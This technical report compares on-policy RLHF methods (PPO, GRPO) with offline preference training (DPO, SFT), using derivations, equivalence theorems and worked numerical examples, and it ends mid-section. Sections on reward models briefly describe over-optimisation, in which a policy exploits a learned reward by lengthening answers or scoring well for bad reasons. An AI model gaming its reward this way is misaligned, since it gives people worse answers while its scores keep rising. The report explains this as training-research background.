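# On-policy RLHF and supervised training on preference data: how much they differ in practice

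## What the question asks and what on-policy means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. A developer first trains the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues text fluently but doesn't reliably answer questions. Later rounds of training, including RLHF, turn it into an assistant and are together known as post-training. Comparisons are useful at this stage because people can often pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write an ideal one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

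Developers can use such judgements in two broad ways. The easier way is to train the model directly on the judged responses, which are a fixed set of texts. The harder way is to have the model generate new responses throughout training, score each one, and adjust the model according to the scores. Responses generated by the current model are called "on-policy", and classic RLHF relies on them. This report asks whether the extra work produces a meaningfully different model, and whether developers who describe their training as on-policy really train that way.

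The names of methods don't reliably answer either question. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that people use the term RLHF even where no human gave feedback or no reinforcement learning took place. "Supervised" is also ambiguous, since it can mean imitating the preferred responses or training on the contrast between preferred and rejected ones. These two methods are different enough that a result about one may not hold for the other.

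### The model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A language model fits that description. It produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole response $y$:

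$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the text so far the state and the next token the action. Below, "the policy" always means the model in training, seen as this distribution over responses. A rollout is a response sampled from the policy during training.

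The simplest form of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given target responses. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

which is a sum over tokens. Each token of the target becomes more probable given the tokens before it. Developers normally run SFT on good example responses before they bring in any preferences, and they keep a frozen copy of the result, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to check later training against.

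### From judgements to scores

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt with a label for the better one: a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. To turn such labels into numbers, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of response A beating response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

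$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change these probabilities.

A reward model is a network, usually a language model with its output layer replaced, that learns to estimate these scores. Training minimises

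$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the whole dataset of pairs, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's own parameters. The loss is large when the loser outscores the winner. Once trained, the reward model will return a score for any response at all, including responses unlike anything in its training data. Much of the trouble with RLHF starts there.

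### The objective and the algorithms that pursue it

RLHF then looks for a policy whose responses score well without straying far from the reference model:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second subtracts a penalty for drift from the reference model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that difference. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

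On-policy sampling comes from the expression $y \sim \pi_\theta$, which means that the average is taken over responses from the policy being trained. Each update changes the distribution of those responses, so the most direct way to estimate the average is to sample again. SFT avoids this problem because it averages over a fixed dataset.

REINFORCE is the plainest algorithm for this job. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, writes its update in essentially this form:

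$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled response more probable. The score $r$, usually with the KL penalty already subtracted, measures how good the response was. The baseline $b$ is a typical score, such as the batch average, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The update makes a response more probable if its score is above the baseline and less probable if it is below, and a larger gap produces a larger change. REINFORCE uses each response for one update and then discards it.

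Generating text is slow, so throwing it away is expensive. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm of classic RLHF, takes several updates from the same batch. After the first of them the responses no longer come from the current policy but from a slightly older one, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. PPO corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and it limits, or clips, how far that ratio can carry an update. With $w_t$ for the ratio at token $t$, the quantity that PPO tries to raise is

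$$\begin{cases} A_t \cdot \min(w_t,\; 1+\varepsilon) & \text{for a good token } (A_t > 0) \\ A_t \cdot \max(w_t,\; 1-\varepsilon) & \text{for a bad token } (A_t < 0) \end{cases}$$

The advantage, $A_t$, measures how much better than expected a token turned out to be. PPO trains another network, the value model, to estimate what to expect. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, PPO stops raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage once the token is 20% more probable than when the policy sampled it. If the token has instead become less probable, PPO applies the full correction. Lambert describes one to four updates per batch as common. A response's staleness is the number of updates since the policy generated it, and PPO is designed to work with slightly stale responses.

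Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps the clipped ratio and drops the value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

It also puts the KL penalty in the loss rather than in the reward. DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per question and made one update per batch. With a single update, the old and new policies are identical, so the ratio is 1 and the clipping has no effect.

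Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from the paper by Rafailov and colleagues, does without both the reward model and the sampling. It trains the policy on the preference pairs with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big), \qquad s_\theta(y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

This is the reward model's loss with the learned score replaced by $s_\theta$, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. This replacement follows from the KL-penalised objective.

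### One pair, three treatments

Suppose the dataset contains a prompt about how long to boil an egg, along with two responses. Response A is "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one." Response B is "That depends on many factors." An annotator preferred A.

SFT on the winner uses A as the target. Training raises the probability of "Seven", then of "minutes" after "Seven", and so on to the end of the response. B may become less probable, but only because probabilities sum to one, so raising A's probability lowers the total for other responses. The comparison serves only to select A, and the update would be the same if A had been the only response collected.

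DPO uses both. At the start the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, the sigmoid returns 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The gradient then raises the log-probability of A and lowers that of B. If $\beta = 0.1$ and some updates make A twice as probable as under the reference model and B half as probable, the loss falls to about 0.63. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. A policy that had halved the probability of A and cut that of B to an eighth would have the same loss, and the lost probability would have gone to responses that aren't in any pair. Lambert describes a fall in both probabilities as a known weakness of DPO in practice.

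With a reward model and PPO, the pair does its work early. The reward model learns to score A above B, say at 1.2 against 0.2, which amounts to a 73% chance that a person prefers A. After that the pair drops out. The policy receives the bare prompt and generates something new, perhaps response C, "Six to seven minutes for a soft yolk, then cool it under the tap", and on another attempt response D, "Eggs are a good source of protein." The reward model gives C a score of 1.5 and D a score of −0.5. If the expected score is 0.5, C has an advantage of +1 and D of −1, and PPO makes C more probable and D less. (GRPO, with these two responses as its group, arrives at the same advantages, since their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 1.)

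The example shows the intuitive case for on-policy training. This policy has a habit of answering with nutritional facts. The habit appeared in PPO's samples, but no pair in the dataset shows it, so DPO has no example of it to push down. As Ivison and colleagues point out, PPO can also train on prompts for which nobody ever judged a response. The example also shows the intuitive worry, which is that no person has read C or D. The reward model extrapolates their scores from pairs like A and B, and if it has learned to score longer answers higher, PPO will lengthen the answers.

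### Three questions in one phrase

"On-policy or not" sounds like a single property of a training method. It runs together at least three.

Zhao and colleagues define on-policy learning solely by who wrote the responses. In on-policy learning, the policy learns from its own current rollouts, while off-policy learning uses responses from elsewhere, including another model or an earlier version of the same one. They separate this from the distinction between offline and online, which concerns whether collection stops before training begins or continues alongside it. *BPO* (2024), a paper on online preference training, is stricter and reserves "on-policy" for methods that train on current samples throughout. The line is hard to draw in the standard DPO recipe, where Rafailov and colleagues have the reference model generate both responses in each pair. Those responses are on-policy at the first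 update, because the policy and the reference model are still the same. A thousand updates later they are off-policy, even though the dataset hasn't changed. Many developers instead download public pairs that other models wrote, which are off-policy from the start. Coverage is then what matters, meaning how well the responses in the dataset represent those that a good policy would give. Lambert also records a looser usage, in which preference data counts as "on-policy" if the model in training wrote some of the responses in the pool.

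Methods also differ in who or what judges the responses, and when. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) attributes the usual fixed dataset to the cost and delay of gathering human feedback. A reward model can replace the human judge and score rollouts instantly. A general-purpose language model can also be prompted to choose between responses. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes this as the method of Guo and colleagues (2024), in which the current policy produces two responses at every iteration and the judge picks one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) covers one scheme in which the policy grades its own responses on a five-point scale. For mathematics, a program can check the final answer, and that check stays valid as the policy changes.

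The last is whether training pushes bad responses down, or only pulls good ones up. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, call the downward push a negative gradient and sort methods by whether they have one. All four combinations exist:

- PPO samples from the current policy and pushes bad responses down.
- DPO pushes them down without sampling.
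- SFT on winners does neither.
- Online best-of-n samples several responses, keeps the highest-scoring one and fine-tunes on it, so it is on-policy but has no negative gradient.

A comparison between PPO and SFT on winners therefore changes two things at once, and a gap between them cannot say which one mattered.

### A ladder of methods

It helps to set out the main methods from the most static to the freshest.

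| Method | Source of the responses | Source of the judgements | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on winners | Fixed dataset | People or a model, before training | No |
| Offline DPO | Fixed dataset | People or a model, before training | Yes |
| Iterative DPO | Latest model, once per round | People or a model, once per round | Yes |
| Online DPO | Current policy, every step | Reward model or language-model judge, every step | Yes |
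| PPO, frozen reward model | Current policy, every few updates at most | Reward model trained on earlier labels | Yes |
| PPO, fresh human labels | Current policy, every few updates at most | Reward model retrained on new human comparisons | Yes |

Between SFT on winners and offline DPO the data can be identical, pair for pair. Only the treatment of the loser differs.

Iterative DPO repeats DPO in rounds. *3D-Properties* (2024) describes one version: start from an existing preference dataset, train with DPO, collect new response pairs, have people or a model label them, add them to the dataset, and train again. The method is online in a broad sense because data collection continues, but within each round the responses become less on-policy as the model changes, and older pairs may remain in the training data.

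Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, vary how often the model that generates responses is updated. One copy of the model generates responses while another trains, and the generating copy takes on the trained weights every $s$ updates. Training is offline if $s$ is infinite, fully online if $s = 1$, and what they call semi-online in between, with $s$ set to 5, 10 or 100. The set-up also allows freshness and algorithm to be varied separately. On open-ended prompts, a single reward model scores the responses. GRPO uses the scores directly, while DPO pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Online DPO and GRPO therefore differ in how they use the scores, but hardly at all in how fresh the responses are.

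This is easy to miss because people usually compare *offline* DPO with PPO. Moving from one to the other changes the source of the responses, adds a separate reward model, and changes the loss, all at once.

### New responses, old judgements

The step from a frozen reward model to fresh human labels gets less attention than the others, and it probably deserves more. In ordinary RLHF, people compare responses and the reward model learns from their comparisons. The policy then generates new responses, but people don't judge them. The reward model scores them by predicting what the annotators would have said.

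Tajwar and colleagues therefore class on-policy preference training as offline model-based reinforcement learning. The term comes from settings such as robotics, where a system learns a model of its surroundings from a fixed log of past experience and then trains inside that model. A chatbot giving a single response has no surroundings to model, so it only needs to learn the reward. It trains on newly sampled responses, but the preference data used to learn the reward is fixed. So if PPO and DPO start from the same preference pairs, they have the same information about what people want. PPO's rollouts add information only about what the policy currently does.

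The age of the preference labels matters because the policy changes during training. As its responses drift away from those the annotators saw, the reward model has to extrapolate further, and the policy may find responses that score well for bad reasons. Over-optimisation means training past the point where true quality starts to fall while the score keeps rising. The KL penalty slows the drift, but refreshing the labels is a more thorough remedy. *DeepSeekMath* tries a version of this, retraining the reward model on samples from the current policy mixed with 10% of older data, on the grounds that an old reward model may no longer be adequate for supervising a changed policy. Its labels came from checking answers by rule, which costs far less than asking people. Even in the most on-policy setup, then, people judge only a sample of recent responses, and a reward model trained on those judgements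 scores the policy's rollouts until the next batch of labels.

### Two positions

One view is that RLHF works because it trains on fresh rollouts. A policy that trains on its own responses gets corrected on the mistakes it actually makes. A fixed dataset matches the policy less with every update, and *BPO* notes that off-policy data becomes less effective as this gap widens. If this view is right, offline DPO saves money by giving up what makes RLHF work, and PPO's value model and clipping are engineering details.

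The opposing position is that practice has moved so far from the on-policy ideal that the label means little. Much of the evidence for it comes from Lambert, who writes that policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO are on-policy in their derivation, but that most practitioners run them slightly off-policy. Exact on-policy training is slow because the hardware that updates the model sits idle while the longest responses finish. Many systems therefore generate responses on one set of machines and train on another, and the weights used for generation lag behind. Even with identical weights, the two sets of machines assign slightly different probabilities to the same token because they run different numerical software. Using a reward model trained on old labels takes practice further from the ideal. Meanwhile, DPO users have been resampling between rounds and calling their data on-policy.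 Lambert does not conclude that the label is empty, and he describes systems built on the presumption that nearly on-policy data is good enough.

Both positions could be partly right. A response sampled a few updates ago might keep almost all the benefit of a new one, in which case fresh sampling would matter a great deal even though exact on-policy training hardly mattered. That depends on how quickly the benefit fades as responses age and how old the responses are in real training runs.

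## Theory that the two routes reach the same policy

In theory, there is a good case that fresh responses have no benefit. Idealised versions of RLHF and DPO reach the same policy when trained on the same preference pairs, so sampling is only one way to get there. The argument starts from the simple form of the policy that maximises RLHF's KL-penalised objective.

### Deriving DPO

For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible responses (the prompt $x$ is left out to keep the formulas short):

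$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Now take the reference model and multiply each response's probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so that high-scoring responses gain and low-scoring ones lose. Dividing by the total, $Z$, makes the probabilities sum to one again:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

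Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

Substituting this into the objective reduces it to

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible policy is $\pi^*$.

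This much was known before DPO. It was of little practical use, because $Z$ is a sum over every response the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z$, and it cancels:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)$$

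The probability that a person prefers A now depends only on the optimal policy and the reference model. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy and maximizing the likelihood of the observed labels gives the DPO loss. DPO therefore fits a reward model whose scores are log-ratios between the trainable policy and the reference model. Fitting this reward model also produces the policy that is optimal for its scores.

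### The same result in numbers

Suppose the model can answer the question about boiling an egg in only three ways: A gives the cooking times, B is "That depends on many factors", and D is the remark about protein. Let $\beta = 1$, with the same rewards as earlier.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × $e^{r}$ | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.664 | 0.456 | 0.824 |
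| B | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.611 | 0.419 | −0.176 |
| D | 0.30 | −0.5 | 0.182 | 0.125 | −0.876 |

The fourth column adds up to $Z = 1.457$, whose logarithm is 0.376. Every log-ratio is lower than its reward by that amount, so the gaps between responses are unchanged. A is 1.0 above B and B is 0.7 above D, which correspond to win rates of 73% and 67%. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, in general, rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, every family of such rewards contains one that is the log-ratio of some policy, so DPO loses no generality by using log-ratios.

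PPO would stop at this policy because the reward minus the KL penalty is 0.376 for all three responses, which makes every advantage zero. DPO would stop there too, without needing any rollouts. If annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to D 67% of the time, the DPO loss is lowest when the gaps between log-ratios are 1.0 and 0.7. These two gaps, together with the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, give probabilities of 46%, 42% and 12%.

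SFT on the winning responses reaches a different policy. If the reference model writes both responses in each pair and annotators choose at the same rates, 29% of the winners are A, 50% are B and 21% are D, and SFT copies those proportions. B remains the most common response because the reference model writes it so often. The equivalence therefore holds between RLHF and contrastive training on pairs, but does not extend to imitating preferred responses.

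### When the agreement holds in general

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) work out the conditions under which the two routes reach the same policy. They treat any policy as a "local" reward model, which scores a response by summing the log-probabilities the policy gives its tokens. An ordinary reward model, which takes the whole response and returns one number, is "global". Their central assumption is that local and global reward models can express exactly the same scoring functions.

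Their first theorem leaves out the reference model and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, meaning for spreading probability over many responses. The proof has three steps:

1. Training a reward model and training a policy directly are both searches for the function that makes the labels most probable under Bradley-Terry. With the same functions to choose from, both find the same one, so the learned reward $\hat r(y)$ equals $\log\hat\pi(y)$, where $\hat\pi$ is the directly trained policy.
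2. The reinforcement learning stage aims at the policy proportional to $e^{\hat r(y)}$. But $e^{\log\hat\pi(y)}$ is just $\hat\pi(y)$.
3. The class of available policies contains $\hat\pi$, so exact optimisation returns it.

RLHF therefore reaches the same policy as direct training, even though it trains a reward model first. The second theorem adds the reference model back and shows that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy, provided the network can also represent the best possible policies. Because preference data often leave many solutions equally good, a later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* states both results for sets of optimal policies.

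Swamy and colleagues also interpret both routes geometrically, as projections. A projection finds the member of a restricted class that is closest to some target. KL divergence isn't symmetric, so it can measure closeness in two ways. Forward KL averages over the target and heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to outputs that are common under the target. Minimising it over data is the same as maximum likelihood. Reverse KL averages over the model's output and penalises the model for producing outputs that are rare under the target.

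Forward and reverse KL can rank models differently. Suppose the target gives 49% to each of two good answers and 2% to a nonsense answer, and only two models are available. The first model gives 98% to one good answer and 1% to each of the other answers. The second gives a third to each answer. Forward KL is 1.58 for the first model and 0.32 for the second, so the second is much better by that measure. Reverse KL is 0.63 for the first and 0.68 for the second, so the first is slightly better.

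Direct training projects the preference labels onto the class of policies by minimizing forward KL. RLHF first projects the labels onto the class of reward models, also with forward KL, and then projects the result onto the policies with reverse KL. If the policy class contains the target, both kinds of KL are zero there, so the direction makes no difference. When the reward and policy classes match, the policy class always contains the target of RLHF's second projection, so training a reward model first makes the final policy neither better nor worse.

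A third theorem concerns SPIN, a self-play method that learns from demonstrations by building preference pairs with a human-written response as the winner and the model's own response as the loser. Swamy and colleagues show that with a linear loss, SPIN's expected update is identical to that of SFT, because pushing down the model's own samples has no effect on average. For example, a policy might write A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, with one adjustable score, or logit, for each. Pushing down a sampled A lowers A's logit by 0.3 units, and pushing down a sampled B raises it by 0.7 units. Weighted by how often A and B are sampled, these changes cancel exactly.

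This theorem implies that on-policy samples are useless, and it needs no assumption about reward models. But the cancellation it relies on fails with DPO's logistic loss, which gives each pair its own weight. It also fails if the losing responses come from an older version of the policy.

### Rollouts contain no new judgements

An argument from information theory reaches the same conclusion more simply. According to the data processing inequality, processing data cannot increase the information they contain about their source. Training a reward model on the labels and scoring rollouts with it are both processing, so they can lose information about people's preferences but not add any. Swamy and colleagues also point out that the reward model is enough, in principle, to compute the optimal policy by planning over all possible continuations, without sampling.

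The inequality is sound, but it doesn't account for the computation needed to extract information from the labels, so it doesn't show how much of that information a given training run will extract. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which determines its own solution but becomes easier to solve when a few more squares are filled in. They consider whether redundant samples might help a policy in the same way.

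The inequality also applies only if every judgement comes from the same pairs. New human labels, a program that checks answers, and a reward model trained on extra comparisons all add information that offline DPO doesn't have. When RLHF with a better-informed reward model beats DPO, the extra information may fully explain why.

### Reading SFT as reinforcement learning

Since 2025 a number of papers have argued that the methods themselves are the same thing in different notation. For SFT, the starting point is a comparison of gradients that *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets out. SFT averages over responses in a dataset, and a policy gradient averages over the policy's own responses and multiplies by a reward. *GFT* (2026) converts one into the other by importance sampling, which corrects an average for having drawn from a different distribution. For a target response $y^\star$ the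 conversion amounts to

$$\nabla\log\pi(y^\star) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^\star]}{\pi(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y = y^\star]$ is 1 if the policy reproduces the target exactly and 0 otherwise. SFT is then reinforcement learning with a reward for an exact match, divided by the probability of that match. If the target has a probability of one in a thousand, the policy would find it once in a thousand attempts and receive a reward of 1,000. The algebra is right, but no one could train this way on long responses, because the policy would practically never hit the target. SFT works because someone has supplied the answer.

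Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, make a more useful connection. They consider data that someone has filtered, so that good responses stay in and bad ones drop out, and show that SFT on such data maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. Write $\mu$ for the distribution that produced the unfiltered responses and $R$ for a reward of 1 or 0. Since $u \ge 1 + \log u$ for any positive $u$,

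$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}R(y)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[R(y)\Big(1+\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\Big)\right]$$

provided $\mu$ gives some probability to everything the policy can write. Apart from constants, the right-hand side is the SFT objective on the responses that survived the filter. The two sides are equal when the policy matches $\mu$. Once the policy makes a good response ten times as probable as $\mu$ did, that response counts for 10 on the left and 3.3 on the right. The bound loosens as the policy moves away from its data. Qin and Springenberg tighten it by reweighting the responses, and sampling again would also restore it.

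The need to resample is easier to see with graded rewards. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes SFT that weights each response by its reward and discards those with negative rewards. This training is stable and pulls the policy towards the reward-weighted version of the data. Suppose two responses are equally common in the data and have rewards of 1 and 0.5. The policy settles at 67% for the better one and stays there however long training continues. Sampling from the new policy and training again gives 80%, and another round gives 89%. SFT on filtered data becomes full reinforcement learning, in this case REINFORCE without a baseline, only when it is on-policy, with new samples replacing the old ones after every update.

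### Reading GRPO as DPO

GRPO has a closer relationship with DPO. Suppose a checker marks each of $G$ rollouts right or wrong, and $k$ are right. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO's formula for the advantages gives the update

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\Big(\text{mean of }\nabla\log\pi\text{ over right responses} \;-\; \text{mean over wrong ones}\Big)$$

GRPO's update is a contrast between better and worse responses, as in DPO, multiplied by a factor. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that this factor is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With eight rollouts, it is 0.5 if four are right, 0.33 if one is right, and zero if all are right or all are wrong. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) writes the same objective as a sum over all pairs of one right and one wrong response. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that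 GRPO and DPO have the same pairwise directions and differ only in the positive weights they put on them.

*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests this reading by cutting the group to two rollouts. A group of two gives a very poor estimate of the average score, so if GRPO depended on a good estimate, it should do badly. It retained 98.1% of the performance of groups of sixteen, with 12.5% of the rollouts and 21% of the training time. With two rollouts, the advantages are +1 and −1 when one is right and the other wrong, and zero otherwise, which makes the method an online form of DPO. This is good evidence that GRPO's performance comes mostly from the contrast between right and wrong responses, but not that offline DPO would do as well, since the model trained on its own responses in both versions. Wu and colleagues name online versus offline training as the main remaining difference.

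Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, denies that GRPO and DPO are equivalent. His algorithm, Opal, reduces preference losses to a standard form and checks whether they match. GRPO fails this test because the weight on a pair of responses depends on the rest of the group. In a group of eight, the advantages of a right and a wrong response differ by 2.0 if four responses are right, but by 3.0 if only one is. This result is compatible with the equivalence proofs because they allow the weights to differ and Gaikwad doesn't. The weights still matter in training. DPO's weight shrinks as the policy learns to rank a pair correctly, and Rafailov and colleagues found that removing it can cause a model to degenerate. GRPO has no such weight, but sampling new responses from the current policy probably has part of the same effect, since a response that has become improbable is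 seldom sampled and pushed down again.

Gaikwad's results also show that algebraic equivalence establishes little about whether the two routes reach the same policy. Ten of the 33 methods he examines, including DPO, reduce to one form, and he classes two of those ten as online. Opal compares loss functions without considering where the responses came from, and it doesn't cover PPO because PPO has no pairs to compare. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) has a similar limit. It describes GRPO as SFT with a weight on each token, but GRPO still differs from ordinary SFT because the weights can be negative and the responses come from a recent version of the policy.

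Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the boldest of these claims in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*. They study a simpler version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They start from the same formula for the optimal policy as DPO, with the current policy as the reference model. At the optimum, reward minus penalty must be equal for any two responses, as it was for the three egg responses. They square the difference for each pair of responses in the group, add up the squares, and take one gradient step. This gives exactly the usual update, and the derivation doesn't depend on the policy having written the responses.

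So the update makes sense regardless of where the responses came from, but Yao and colleagues are clear that repeating it may not lead to a good policy. Their squared loss has the right minimum if there are unlimited samples that cover the possible responses well. With finite data, the method needs a reasonable balance of responses and some limit on the size of each update. They argue that clipping matters in GRPO mainly because it limits the update size.

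### Which assumptions are doubtful

The theorems on RLHF and DPO assume matched function classes, exact optimisation and, once the reference model is included, a network that can represent the best policies. They hold even if the preference model is wrong or coverage is poor. However, if the preference model is wrong, the shared policy may not be one that people want, and if coverage is poor, the labels may fit more than one policy. Swamy and colleagues find in their own experiments that online training beats offline training, so the assumptions can't all hold in practice.

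The Bradley-Terry preference model is almost certainly wrong. It gives each response a single score, which can't always represent a group's preferences. If one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that. But both routes fit the same wrong model to the same labels, so they can still reach the same policy, though it may not be one that people want.

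The assumption of matched function classes is reasonable, since developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy. It is less clear that training finds a good reward model and a good policy equally easily, and Swamy and colleagues attribute the gap they observe to a difference in how easily each is found. The two routes can also differ in their training data, because the strongest reward models are trained on a wider range of data than the usual offline preference sets contain.

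Exact optimisation doesn't happen in practice, and it is often impossible because the loss has no minimum. If A won its only comparison with B, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between their implicit rewards grows. The reward model's loss has the same problem. Developers stop after a pass or two through the data, so the final policy depends on the path training took, which differs between PPO and DPO.

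Adequate coverage is the condition most in doubt. If no annotator saw response D, the labels for A and B determine only the ratio of their probabilities, so a policy that gives D 12% can have the same DPO loss as one that gives it 90%. The theorems still hold, because a reward model trained on the same labels can also give D any score. Swamy and colleagues can therefore say that the two routes share the same optimal policies whatever the coverage. But a training run ends at one policy from that set, and only PPO samples D and applies the KL penalty to it, so PPO and DPO can produce very different policies from the same data.

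## Theory that the source of the responses matters

Theorists have formalised the concern about coverage by comparing the dataset with the responses a trained policy might give. Their results tend to favour training on the policy's own samples, but several assume conditions that ordinary RLHF doesn't meet, especially a supply of fresh, correct labels.

### Defining coverage

Coverage compares how often a policy gives a response with how often the source of the dataset gave it. If the reference model wrote the dataset, the comparison is the ratio

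$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

A ratio of 100 means the policy gives the response 100 times as often as the reference model does. Annotators will have seen few examples of it, and any mistake about its quality counts 100 times as heavily.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses two conditions on this ratio. Global coverage means that one constant, $C_{\text{glo}}$, bounds the ratio for every possible policy and every response. Local coverage requires a bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model. Single-policy coverage is weaker still and applies only to the good policy that training should match. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) measures single-policy coverage by averaging the ratio over that policy's responses.

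In the egg example, the reference model gave A 20% of the time, B 50% and D 30%. A policy that always answers A has a ratio of 5, and no policy can have a higher one, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is 5. The optimal policy has an average ratio of 1.4. Ratios can be far larger for real text. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 1 in $10^{30}$, so a policy that always gave that response would have a ratio of about $10^{30}$. Any guarantee that depends on global coverage of individual responses is therefore useless for a language model.

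### A response that no pair mentions

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a very small example of DPO going wrong for lack of coverage. There are three possible responses. The reference model gives each of the first two a probability of 0.5 and never writes the third. The dataset holds a single pair, in which the first response beat the second. If the trained policy gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

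$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive, however small $a$ is. A policy that gives the preferred response with probability 0.1, the rejected response with probability 0, and a response nobody has judged with probability 0.9 therefore minimises the loss as well as one that always gives the preferred response.

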